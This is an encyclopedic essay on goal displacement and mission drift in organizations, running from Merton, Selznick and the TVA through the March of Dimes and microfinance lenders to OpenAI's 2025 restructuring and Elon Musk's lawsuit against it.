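# Mission drift and goal displacement, from Merton to the AI labs

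## Goal displacement: how an organization's means replace its ends

Goal displacement occurs when an organization's means, such as its rules or its own upkeep, replace the ends they once served. It is one of the oldest ideas in the sociology of organizations. A party builds an apparatus to win elections, and its officials come to care mostly about the apparatus. A welfare office writes rules so that its clerks treat applicants fairly, and the clerks keep applying the rules even when they do the applicants no good. Claims of displacement need a baseline, usually the organization's mission, which is the purpose it says it exists to serve. Sociologists also distinguish professed goals, which an organization states, from operative goals, which its daily decisions serve, and displacement opens a gap between them. Scholars of charities later adopted a related term, mission drift, for cases where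 an organization's conduct departs from its mission. Critics have since accused AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic of mission drift.

The sociologists who developed the idea in the first half of the twentieth century agreed that displacement was common but disagreed about how it happens. The disagreement matters in practice because each mechanism leaves different evidence.

### Merton: rules that become ends

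The classic account is a 1940 essay by the American sociologist Robert Merton, reprinted in his *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Merton was responding to the German sociologist Max Weber, who had praised bureaucracy (a hierarchy of trained, salaried officials working under general rules) for its precision and efficiency. Merton accepted most of this but asked what problems the same features caused.

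Merton argues that a bureaucracy works only if its officials behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. This devotion leads officials to treat the rules as absolute rather than as means to a purpose. The rules then get in the way when a case comes up that the people who wrote them did not foresee. The same features that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

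Merton's argument depends mostly on the step from devotion to rules to treating them as absolutes. He explained this step by comparing discipline to the safety margin an engineer adds when designing the supports of a bridge. To be sure of enough discipline, an organization instills more than it technically needs. Promotion by seniority, pensions and regular raises also reward officials who conform, and since colleagues hardly compete with one another, they close ranks against outsiders. Officials who feel slighted by a newly elected superior may withhold information from him, or bring him more documents than he can sign, let alone read. Merton thought self-interest explained only part of this. He wrote that officials, like even pickpockets, also take pride in their craft.

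Merton illustrates the whole process with the case of Bernt Balchen, Admiral Byrd's pilot on the flight over the South Pole. Balchen, a Norwegian, had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. The authorities refused him his citizenship papers because the expedition to Antarctica had interrupted his residence. He had sailed under the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a base called Little America in a region to which the United States had some claim. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil without trespassing on international questions outside its authority.

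The case illustrates goal displacement better than it proves it. The bureau's answer isn't obviously foolish, because a clerk who ruled that a piece of Antarctica belonged to the United States would have been making foreign policy. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the general point in *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues. He wrote that many of the examples in the literature have nothing to do with goals. Either the organization should have updated an inflexible procedure or picked a better one, or the researcher was holding it to an unrealistic standard. Many organizations would also fall into disorder if each employee could drop the rules and act on a private, partial view of what the goals require. Merton did not count how often rules defeat their purpose and how often they serve it, but he did show how sensible arrangements can produce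 goal displacement without anybody behaving badly.

### Selznick and Michels: the business of keeping going

Philip Selznick, who studied under Merton at Columbia University, described a different route to goal displacement in his 1943 article "An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy". Anyone who wants to do something on a large scale has to delegate, and the people who take on the work acquire problems of their own because of their position as agents. Their interests begin to diverge from those of whoever set the goal. Selznick wrote that running an organization generates problems that have "no necessary (and often an opposed) relationship" to its professed goals (quoted on Quotewise). These problems are specific, immediate and mainly internal, and they take up more and more of the participants' time and thought until they replace the professed goal in practice.

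Merton's official fails by being too rigid. Selznick's can be a skilled manager who bends rules when necessary and still spends the whole week on budgets, staffing and quarrels with other departments. Merton's kind of displacement shows up in procedures that no longer help anyone, while Selznick's is easier to find in calendars, agendas and what the organization has been willing to trade away.

Both men drew on Robert Michels, who had studied Germany's socialist parties and labor unions in a 1911 book. As Blau and colleagues summarize his "iron law of oligarchy", even egalitarian parties need central control and a permanent staff to win, and their leaders become nearly indispensable and so concerned with protecting the organization that they trade its radical aims for moderate ones its opponents can tolerate. The law has at least one well-documented exception, the International Typographical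 Union, the American printers' union, which kept a working two-party system in its internal elections. Researchers who studied the union in the 1950s traced this to its many clubs, associations and strong locals, which trained new leaders and gave the opposition a base. The case refines Michels's law more than it refutes it, by showing that organized groups of members can hold back the tendency toward rule by officials.

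### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick's best-known evidence comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation that Congress chartered in 1933 to build electric power and navigation works in a poor river basin of the American South. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) centers on the agency's decision to run its agricultural program with local institutions, above all the land-grant colleges (state universities with a duty to teach agriculture) and their extension services, which advised farmers locally. According to *Crisis Behind The TVA*, in Invention & Technology, the founding act gave three directors equal shares in running the agency, and the one who took charge of agriculture, Harcourt Morgan, came from a land-grant college himself, as president of the University of Tennessee and its former dean of agriculture.

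Selznick called this kind of arrangement cooptation, which he defined as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership or policy-making "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in Betz, 1964, *Philip Selznick*). According to Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, cooptation won the TVA the support of powerful local and national groups, and the agency escaped dissolution for long enough to build up its core business, electrical power. In return, they write, it came to defend the interests of relatively prosperous farmers and opposed conservation policies it was supposed to promote. Selznick concluded that people can act on a large scale only through human structures, and that these structures "generate new centers of need and power" that come between the actor and the goal. He called this problem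 the recalcitrance of the tools of action.

Whether this counts as displacement depends on which of the TVA's aims one puts first. Perrow, in the survey by Blau and colleagues, treats the affair as a trade. The TVA's backers wanted public power, and the agency won support for it by helping well-to-do farmers instead of needy ones. On this reading, the agency gave up one part of its mission to secure a larger part, as a sensible administrator might do on purpose. The case for displacement is that a decision about how to administer a farm program changed what the TVA as a whole stood for and turned it against policies it had existed to advance. Selznick seems to have seen this as a matter of degree. In a talk for the book's fiftieth anniversary, reprinted as *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (2015), he warned against letting cooptation compromise too many of an organization's positive goals,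 which leaves room for compromising some.

Richard Colignon's *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis, challenges the basis of Selznick's account, which explained the outcome largely by the needs of the organization. Colignon traces the agency's history from its origins as a munitions plant in the First World War to its consolidation as the country's largest electric utility. He explains the outcome by conflict among particular people who wanted different things, and points to the Depression, New Deal politics, the promise of electricity, rival ideologies, and the maneuvers of a network of policy-makers. Others had already complained that Selznick reified organizations by treating "the TVA" as a creature with a character of its own, though Betz thought this did little harm as long as it did not get in the way of asking clear questions.

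If Colignon is right, "displacement" is partly the wrong word, since it implies that something pushed aside one original goal. The founding act created three equal directors, which fits his account better than Selznick's. An agency whose leaders disagreed about its purpose from the start never had a single goal to lose, and what looks from outside like a change of goals may be one faction winning. The two accounts are partly compatible, since factions often win because they can offer the organization security. But Selznick's account leads readers to ask what the organization needed in order to survive, while Colignon's leads them to ask who gained.

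Cooptation is similarly ambiguous. A 2021 chapter, *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields*, presents it as a way for leaders to appear to share power while keeping it. But the outsiders whom the TVA let in also changed the agency's policy. An organization that brings in its critics or patrons may tame them or be redirected by them, and an observer can't tell which has happened from the formal arrangement alone. The TVA case also anticipates what later theorists called resource dependence, the influence that funders, customers and suppliers gain over an organization that needs what they provide.

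### Why intangible goals are easier to displace

Some goals are more easily displaced than others. In 1968 the sociologists W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens linked the difference to intangibility. A goal is intangible when nobody can say precisely what would count as reaching it. "Strengthen rural life" is an intangible goal, unlike "build a dam at this site."

The reason follows from both mechanisms above. Rules, budgets and membership figures are concrete and quick to check. If the goal is vague, staff have only these to judge their work by, and so do the people who decide whether to promote or dismiss them. Funders face the same difficulty. Perrow noted that a legislature paying for a public welfare agency may be content to have the agency exist, as evidence of some effort, and may take no further interest unless complaints come in. The agency is then free to pursue other goals. It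 can go on professing its stated goal for decades, because no result could show that the agency had failed to meet it.

This also makes displacement hard to detect. One way to find it is to compare an organization's official statements with its effective policies, as Perrow did in his own study of a general hospital, which he describes in the survey by Blau and colleagues. As control passed from trustees to doctors and then to administrators, the hospital's policies changed sharply. It moved from serving poor Jewish patients toward serving middle-class Jews and gentiles, put more weight on research relative to teaching, and began competing with non-Jewish hospitals, which it had previously avoided. The official statements changed only gradually, so someone who read only those would have missed most of this. The study shows that the hospital's operative goals changed, but it doesn't settle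 whether the change was bad, since a hospital whose technology and patients are changing has reasons to change too.

Nobody can ever announce that an organization has achieved an intangible goal, so the question of closing down never arises. It does arise when the goal is tangible, and one large American charity had to answer it in the 1950s.

### The March of Dimes after polio

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to lead the fight against polio, and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) uses the foundation's archives to reconstruct what followed. The foundation raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts through its March of Dimes campaigns, and ran 3,100 county chapters. In 1951, one of its grantees, Jonas Salk, began developing a vaccine.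 That year O'Connor compared himself to a head of General Motors who learns that his "automobile is going to be declared obsolete", and he invited Melvin Glasser, a colleague from the Red Cross, to worry about the foundation's future.

Glasser commissioned surveys in early 1954, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Gallup asked a national sample of 2,000 people what they knew about the foundation, which other health problems they thought important and how far they might support work on them. It also polled the foundation's volunteers. A Columbia University research bureau interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public about their loyalty to the foundation. The answers suggested that the foundation could probably expand into other fields if it kept its middle-class volunteers and local chapters. O'Connor concluded that closing it would be "a criminal disservice to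 the American people".

The announcement that the polio vaccine was safe and effective came on April 12, 1955. The foundation's leaders then considered geriatrics, mental health, arthritis and birth defects as new causes, and O'Connor announced their decision at a press conference in New York in July 1958. The organization, renamed the National Foundation, would keep fighting polio and add research on arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the central nervous system. O'Connor described it as a flexible force, free to meet new health problems as they arose.

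The public was less willing to fund the foundation's wider program. Contributions had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and did not return to that figure until the 1980s, and they took longer still to recover after adjusting for inflation. By 1959 chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for polio patients' care. The recovery began after the foundation narrowed its program. It gave up arthritis to a reorganized Arthritis Foundation in 1964 and concentrated on birth defects, and in 1965 contributions rose for the first time in ten years.

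Baghdady and Maddock blame much of the trouble on a mission that had become "abstract and multifaceted". This fits Warner and Havens's argument, but the timing limits how much it can explain. When the foundation changed its mission in 1958, its total revenue was $35 million, already some 45 percent below what the public alone had given in 1954. Donors were therefore leaving before a new mission could confuse them. O'Connor thought income fell with polio because people identified the March of Dimes with the disease. The recovery is just as hard to attribute to one cause, because the foundation narrowed its focus at the same time as it ran a bigger public education campaign and held its first conference to train volunteer leaders.

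This change could be goal displacement or goal succession, which is the deliberate adoption of a new goal once the old one has been reached or has become irrelevant. The case for displacement is that the leaders started with an organization for raising money and organizing volunteers, then looked for a disease for it to fight. One of Glasser's essential criteria was that the new problem should threaten people of every region and class, because such a problem suited fundraising by small gifts. Glasser had identified aging as a huge public health concern, but O'Connor objected, among other things, that it would not interest the chapters. People choosing purely by need would have given less weight to the chapters' interest.

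They would have given it some weight, though. An organization can fairly consider what it does well when deciding what it should do, and the leaders also asked whether research was likely to make headway and whether the foundation's knowledge of viruses would help. Giving up arthritis also counts in their favor, because officials bent only on growth don't usually hand one of their main fields to a rival, although a foundation so short of money may have found it easier to let go.

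Perrow thought the label depended on the level at which one describes the goal. If the goal was to defeat polio, the foundation adopted a new one, and this was succession. If the goal had always been medical research, or keeping the organization alive, or (following Michels) keeping its top executives in positions of prestige, then only the means had changed. The first description fits better, because polio was the foundation's stated mission and the cause its donors had given to. The leaders' wish to save the organization is plain from their own words, but a change counts as goal succession, whatever the leaders' motives, if the old goal is finished or irrelevant and the new one is chosen deliberately. Both were true in 1958. O'Connor made the change in front of newsreel cameras, and donors who cared only about polio could give elsewhere.

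Other organizations in the survey by Blau and colleagues faced the same choice with less planning. The Townsend organization, which had campaigned for the interests of older Americans, was dying when its leaders went along with a shift from political action to recreation. Fellowship, once a by-product of the campaign, became the reason to belong. The organization had not won its campaign, so the change looks much more like displacement than the foundation's does. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union did the opposite after the defeat of Prohibition. It kept its principles and declined to revive its broader welfare work, and the organization shrank.

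The charge of goal displacement against the foundation is strongest over O'Connor's decision to stop paying for polio patients' care, which had little to do with choosing the next disease. In 1958 he had pledged to continue the payments. The vaccine did nothing for people whom polio had already crippled, so this part of the old mission was unfinished. In 1960 he ended the payments and ordered the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund at headquarters. He did clear the $7 million hospital debt over the following years, and with half the states' chapters insolvent he may have had no way to keep the pledge. But the patients still needed care, and the money that remained went first to old bills and new research.

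## Mission drift in charities and social enterprises

The March of Dimes stopped paying for polio patients' care because its president decided to. Whether a deliberate decision like this counts as mission drift depends on the definition, which management scholars dispute. They adopted the term mostly while studying social enterprises, which try to solve social problems by commercial means. Social enterprises are the standard example of hybrid organizations, which pursue both a social mission and commercial income. The AI company OpenAI, a nonprofit that came to control a business, is another example. Much of the statistical evidence on drift comes from one kind of hybrid, lenders that make very small loans to poor people.

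### What counts as drift

Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organization's actions and its image, which is what they see as central and distinctive about it. In their account, an organization that faces groups with different values starts to act in ways that break with its earlier pattern. Outsiders then judge whether it is still true to itself and whether it is keeping up with the world around it, and they can decide that it is doing one but not the other. A change looks more authentic if the leaders have visibly planned it, and more responsive if it reaches the core of the business. Drift can therefore be useful adaptation. Netflix began by distributing other companies' films, moved into making its own, and prospered. The video rental chain Blockbuster made small adjustments and did not rent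 DVDs online until 2004, seven years after Netflix's founding.

Most of their examples are ordinary companies, whose owners usually want them to adapt. The argument applies less easily to charities, because a change that keeps a charity running may do nothing for the people the charity exists to help.

Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, raise two objections. Earlier researchers had kept the word "drift" for slow, unintended change that people often recognize only in retrospect. If a planned and coordinated change also counts, it's hard to say how drift differs from strategic change. They also object that Grimes and colleagues assume each organization has one clear mission, and they propose three types instead:

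- An organization with a singular mission pursues one purpose, so drift is fairly easy to see.
- An organization with segregated missions pursues several purposes in separate units. One audience may see a change as faithful to the mission while another sees it as drift.
- An organization with integrated missions tries to combine several purposes into a whole, which leaves no obvious baseline. A nanotechnology startup that does more research may be drifting away from commercial work or investing in it.

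Distinguishing the types also changes the predictions. Grimes and colleagues expect conflicting values to cause drift. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues reply that conflict may prevent drift in an organization with several missions, because each group guards its own goal. They also doubt that the public judges planned drift less harshly, since audiences tend to forgive accidents more readily than clear, intentional departures from a mission.

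Grimes and colleagues reply in *Beyond Hybridity* (2020) that the original article already answers the objection about single missions. They have a point, because the article describes organizations as places where factions fight over goals, and cites the long conflict between engineers and finance staff at Ford. But an observer who knows that an organization contains many values still doesn't know which purpose to measure drift from, and that was the critics' main concern.

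Defining drift by perception also makes accusations harder to judge, because the accuser's perception goes a long way toward proving the charge, and a lender with good publicity could abandon the poor without counting as having drifted. A better definition of drift is an actual departure of conduct from mission, with perceptions treated as evidence of it. Critics can then allege either a gradual slide or a planned change, as long as they say which.

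### How funders pull an organization off course

The most common explanation of drift is resource dependence, the power that funders and other backers gain over an organization, as at the TVA. In *Purpose, Commitment and Coordination Around Small Wins*, Wolf and Mair (2019) list it as one of three causes of drift, along with competing demands from the organization's surroundings and the strains of growth. They draw on Chris Cornforth's 2014 work on social enterprises.

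Missions drift toward what funders want because funders can leave more easily than the people an organization serves. An unhappy investor can sell, and an unhappy foundation can decline to renew a grant. The people served often have nowhere else to go, so their dissatisfaction has little effect on the organization's income. Managers who have to meet next month's payroll will deal with the funder's complaint first. Even if nobody argues that the mission should change, the funder's priorities gradually shape what the staff measure, which products they offer and whom they accept as clients.

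Wolf and Mair give the example of the Quinoa school in Berlin, where better-off families pay fees and poorer families pay nothing. The fees make the free places possible, but every additional fee-paying pupil also eases the budget, so the school could end up with far more of them than its founders intended. Wolf and Mair describe this as a risk and do not claim it has happened.

Plenty of money may not prevent mission drift either. Grimes and colleagues propose a U-shaped relationship between leaders' freedom to allocate resources and changes to an organization's core. Leaders with little freedom follow their funders, while leaders with a great deal can pursue pet projects, as when America Online used its record share price to buy Time Warner for $165 billion. Those in between have to concentrate on what their organizations already do. Grimes and colleagues illustrate this idea but do not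 test it. If they are right, a charity with a large endowment can resist pressure from donors but may still drift as its leaders pursue their own interests.

### Yunus against the commercial lenders

Microfinance offers the best test of these ideas because the lenders keep numbers and were publicly accused of mission drift. Muhammad Yunus founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh in 1983 to make small loans to poor people, especially women, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. In a January 2011 New York Times article, *Sacrificing Microcredit for Megaprofits*, he accused commercial lenders of a "worrying 'mission drift'". From about 2005, many nonprofit lenders had become companies. The Mexican bank Compartamos sold shares to the public in 2007, and SKS Microfinance, the largest microfinance lender in India, raised $358 million by selling shares in 2010. Yunus argued that shareholders demand ever-increasing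 profits, and that these can come only from charging the poor higher interest rates. He also blamed commercialization for aggressive marketing and loan collection, and wrote that many Indian borrowers had stopped repaying because they believed lenders were taking advantage of them.

The defenders replied that only commercial capital could expand microfinance to the scale the poor needed. The Financial Access Initiative's *Challenging Dr Yunus* describes seeking profit to attract outside investors as the field's orthodoxy. Donations were a weak foundation, since 41 percent of the 704 lenders in one 2006 data set could not cover their own costs. *Mission Drift of Large MFIs?* (2010) adds that large microfinance institutions reach most of the world's microfinance clients, and that they offer more products than small ones, at lower cost, and serve a larger proportion of women.

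This last argument is a stronger case for large lenders than for investor-owned ones. *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) lists the ten largest lenders in 2007, several of which had grown large without becoming investor-owned companies. Two were Bangladeshi nongovernmental organizations, ASA and BRAC, and one belonged to the Vietnamese state. ASA, BRAC and Grameen together served nearly 20 million clients, while Compartamos served fewer than 600,000. Bangladesh has many more very poor people than Mexico, so the comparison does not prove that Yunus's model works better, but it does show that lenders can reach millions of people without a stock market listing.

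### What the loan data show

Researchers have mostly tested for drift using average loan size, assuming that poorer people take smaller loans. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used rating agencies' data on 379 lenders in 74 countries from 1998 to 2008 to test Yunus's earlier complaint that better-off clients crowd out poorer ones in any credit scheme.

They began with a bank's profit equation. Leaving aside deposits and risk, it reduces to this:

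average loan = (profit per client + cost per client) / margin per dollar lent

Suppose a lender keeps 20 cents on each dollar lent after paying for its funds, and spends $20 to serve each client. It breaks even on a loan of $100. To make a profit of $10 per client, it must either raise the average loan to $150 or keep lending $100 and cut its costs to $10 per client. A lender that becomes efficient enough can therefore earn more without leaving its poorest clients or raising their interest rates. Yunus overlooked this when he wrote that growing profits could come only from higher rates.

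The data fitted the equation, with larger loans where profit per client or costs were higher. The effect of cost was more than 50% larger than that of profit. But the average loan did not grow over the period and tended to be smaller at older lenders, even though income per head in developing countries had roughly doubled. Rural lending and group lending, which usually reaches poorer people, became more common. Only the lenders' stated preference for lending to women weakened. Mersland and Strøm concluded that there was no evidence of drift in the industry as a whole.

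That conclusion is weak evidence about individual lenders. Mersland and Strøm had at most six years of data on each one, and in one of their regressions a lender's loans grew with age after controlling for other factors. The sample consisted of lenders that had sought a rating, mainly to attract outside funding. An industry average can also stay flat while older lenders move upmarket, if enough new ones enter with small loans.

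Average loan size has a more basic weakness. For example, a hypothetical lender starts with 1,000 loans of $100, all to poor clients, and then changes in one of two ways.

| | Loans of $100 | Loans of $1,000 | Average loan | Small loans as a share of all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 0 | $100 | 100% |
| Adds better-off clients to subsidize the poor | 1,000 | 200 | $250 | 83% |
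| Replaces poor clients with better-off ones | 500 | 100 | $250 | 83% |

The lender has dropped no poor clients in the second row and half of them in the third, but the average is $250 in both. The median is $100 in all three rows, and the share of small loans is the same in the second and third, so only a count of poor clients shows the difference.

Armendáriz and Szafarz base their definition of drift on this distinction. They say a lender drifts if it takes on wealthier clients and crowds out poor ones, but not if it uses the wealthier clients to pay for more loans to the poor. The average loan size can also rise while the clients stay the same, through progressive lending, in which a lender gives bigger loans to clients who have repaid smaller ones. In *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?*, CGAP, a microfinance research group housed at the World Bank, explains that lenders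 keep first loans small to limit risk, regardless of how much the client could use and repay.

Differences between countries also distort the figures. Among the ten largest lenders, the four whose main stated mission was reducing poverty made loans averaging about $175 in 2007, while the other six averaged $1,065. As a share of national income per head, using figures for 2006, the averages were closer, at about 25 and 35 percent. All four lenders with a poverty mission worked in Asia, while three of the other six worked in Latin America, where incomes are higher.

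Mersland and Strøm ended by asking whether lenders that had converted from nonprofits to for-profit companies had left their mission. Later panel data on 1,558 lenders over 15 years suggest a shift in that direction. After converting, lenders made significantly larger loans on average, and a significantly smaller percentage of their borrowers were women. This is better evidence than an industry average because it follows the same lenders through the change. It still can't show that poor clients lost their loans, since a lender that keeps every woman and adds men will also report a lower percentage of women. Some lenders may also have converted because they had already decided to seek wealthier clients, in which case the conversion didn't cause the shift.

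Loan size also misses much of what Yunus complained about in 2011. A lender could keep all its poor clients but charge them more and hound them for repayment without changing its average loan size. Armendáriz and Szafarz were surprised that research on drift had ignored interest rates. By their rough estimate, the four lenders with a poverty mission charged about 17 percent on average and the other six about 28 percent. The gap is consistent with Yunus's complaint, but lending costs differ between countries and ten lenders are too few to support a firm conclusion.

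### Boards and legal forms

Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, treat drift as a problem of accountability. The leaders of a hybrid must answer for both social and financial results, and to several groups with a claim on the organization. How hard this is depends on the type of hybrid. A differentiated hybrid earns money from customers in one activity and helps its beneficiaries in another. An integrated hybrid does both through the same activity, as a microfinance lender does, so the people it is supposed to serve pay directly for a price increase that helps its budget.

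Ebrahim and colleagues give the board the job of ranking and reconciling the two objectives. At a lender, this would mean that directors monitor the number of poor clients and the interest they pay as closely as profit, and hold managers responsible for both. Without such a rule, financial results tend to take priority because someone with power expects them every quarter.

Special legal forms are the other common remedy. An ordinary company's social mission has little legal protection, while nonprofit status protects the mission but rules out many business strategies. Legislators have created hybrid forms to protect both social and commercial goals. Wolf and Mair doubt that these do enough. In the research they review, organizations often treated the legal requirements as a matter of compliance, and some for-profit social enterprises added a nonprofit arm mainly to signal their good intentions.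 Requiring directors by law to consider the mission also doesn't ensure that they know how the beneficiaries are doing.

Boards have limits too. Wolf and Mair report that most social enterprises keep conventional boards and that few include representatives of the people they serve. As a result, those people have little say, and often they can't leave either. Boards that mix directors from business and social backgrounds also tend to quarrel. In *An Integrative Model of Hybrid Governance*, Pache, Battilana and Spencer (2023) followed five social enterprises with mixed boards that help people into work. They found that the boards kept attention on both goals through a combination of rules that guaranteed each side its place and steady work by leaders to help directors understand one another and the managers. A study of five organizations can show how this arrangement works, but not how often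 it prevents drift.

### The four claims in a charge of drift

A full charge of mission drift makes four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The mission had definite content. A critic has to be able to say what conduct would have violated it. The best evidence is in charters, founding statements and appeals to donors that predate the dispute, since both sides have reasons to reinterpret the mission later. Compartamos described its main mission as creating "development opportunities", which a $450 loan to a shopkeeper might serve as well as a $67 loan to a laborer. If the organization had several missions, the critic also needs to show what it had promised about their order of importance.

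2. Conduct departed from the mission. This calls for records of what the organization did, such as whom it served, what it charged and how it spent its money. A new slogan or legal status is weak evidence by itself. So is an average, as the loan example shows.

3. Pressure from outside or inside, and not better reasons about means, caused the departure. The pressure may come from funders, or from the devotion to rules and the needs of upkeep that Merton and Selznick described. This claim separates drift from strategic change, even when the leaders acted deliberately. It is usually the hardest to prove, because leaders under pressure can also have good reasons. Board minutes and letters help, and so does timing. Suspicion is fair if leaders rejected an argument for years and accepted it once an investor made it a condition. The question to ask is whether they would have made the same change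 without the pressure.

4. The mission is served worse. The right comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which may be quite different from the organization's past. A lender that refused investors might have gone on serving the poor, or it might have run out of money. Similar organizations that did not make the change offer the best evidence. The defenders of commercial microfinance direct most of their case at this claim, by arguing that more capital means more poor clients, and Yunus answers them with Grameen, which he says paid for most of its branches out of local deposits.

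## OpenAI's change from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

The charge of mission drift against OpenAI is unusually well documented. The attorneys general of California and Delaware each reviewed its restructuring for a year or more, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk put its founders' testimony and one founder's private journal before a jury. The evidence is strong that investors' demands shaped the restructuring, but much weaker that the change left humanity worse off.

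### From laboratory to public benefit corporation

Musk, Sam Altman and nine others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity. By 2017, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO*, the founders were convinced they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018. That year OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of its mission and principles. The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

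In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment. The nonprofit controlled the company and had a right to all profits above the caps. According to Alnoor Ebrahim, Microsoft first invested $1 billion, with returns capped at 100 times that sum and no seat on the nonprofit's board.

The nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, saying it no longer had confidence in him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

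In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end nonprofit control and have its business run by a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Former employees and other charities asked the two attorneys general to block the plan. In May 2025 Altman announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a decision he attributed to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). The new plan still removed the profit caps. OpenAI completed the restructuring on these terms on October 28, 2025.

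### Who holds what

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds ordinary stock in the business and a warrant, which is a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26 percent of the stock, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

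The other holding is a special class of shares, Class N, with the power to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the Foundation could sell its whole 26 percent and still choose the board. Ebrahim is therefore wrong to infer from the size of the stake that the nonprofit gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. Its control is not absolute, though, because shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can also remove directors, up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

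The attorneys general attached about 20 conditions to their consent. The most important, set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security matters. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees these matters and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board. OpenAI also had to add a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board within a year and publish annual reports on its progress toward the mission.

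The December 2024 plan would have removed much of this, and critics got it restored. The table draws on *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the plan.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control of the business | Full, at management level | Only a minority shareholder's | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
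| Mission ranks above profit | In all decisions | No | In safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2% of equity, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26% of equity, then worth $130 billion, plus the warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No special right |

The coalition regrets that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover other decisions where money and mission can conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security matter, so it is also unclear exactly which decisions the rule does cover.

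### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given the nonprofit about $38 million, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). She also dismissed the claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026), but the judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

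The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors never got past the first question on the verdict form. Musk had three years to sue. He argued that the breach was complete, or at least known to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit dated from 2019. The jury could accept OpenAI's timeline without deciding whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, called the decision "substantive" and said the facts showed a mission-driven nonprofit, but the verdict supports him only on Musk's delay.

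Even a ruling on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI drifted from its mission, because an organization can drift without breaking a promise that a particular donor could enforce in court. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk gave his money without conditions, which would leave him no charitable trust to enforce.

### The missing word "safely"

To make a full case that OpenAI has drifted from its mission, critics must first show that the mission had definite content, and they often start with OpenAI's tax filings. For years OpenAI told the tax authorities that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim found that the filing for 2024, released in November 2025, instead gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". He concluded that the board had apparently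 abandoned its mission of safety. Gioino (2026) likewise reported in Fortune that OpenAI had removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured.

The change on the tax form is poor evidence that OpenAI gave up a commitment to safety in 2025. The newer wording comes from the Charter, and OpenAI had been using it in public since 2018. The 2015 founding announcement also left "safely" out of its stated goal, which was to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. The Charter has a separate section on long-term safety, and the attorneys general required the new company to publish the Charter as its guiding principles. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) also describes the mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI.

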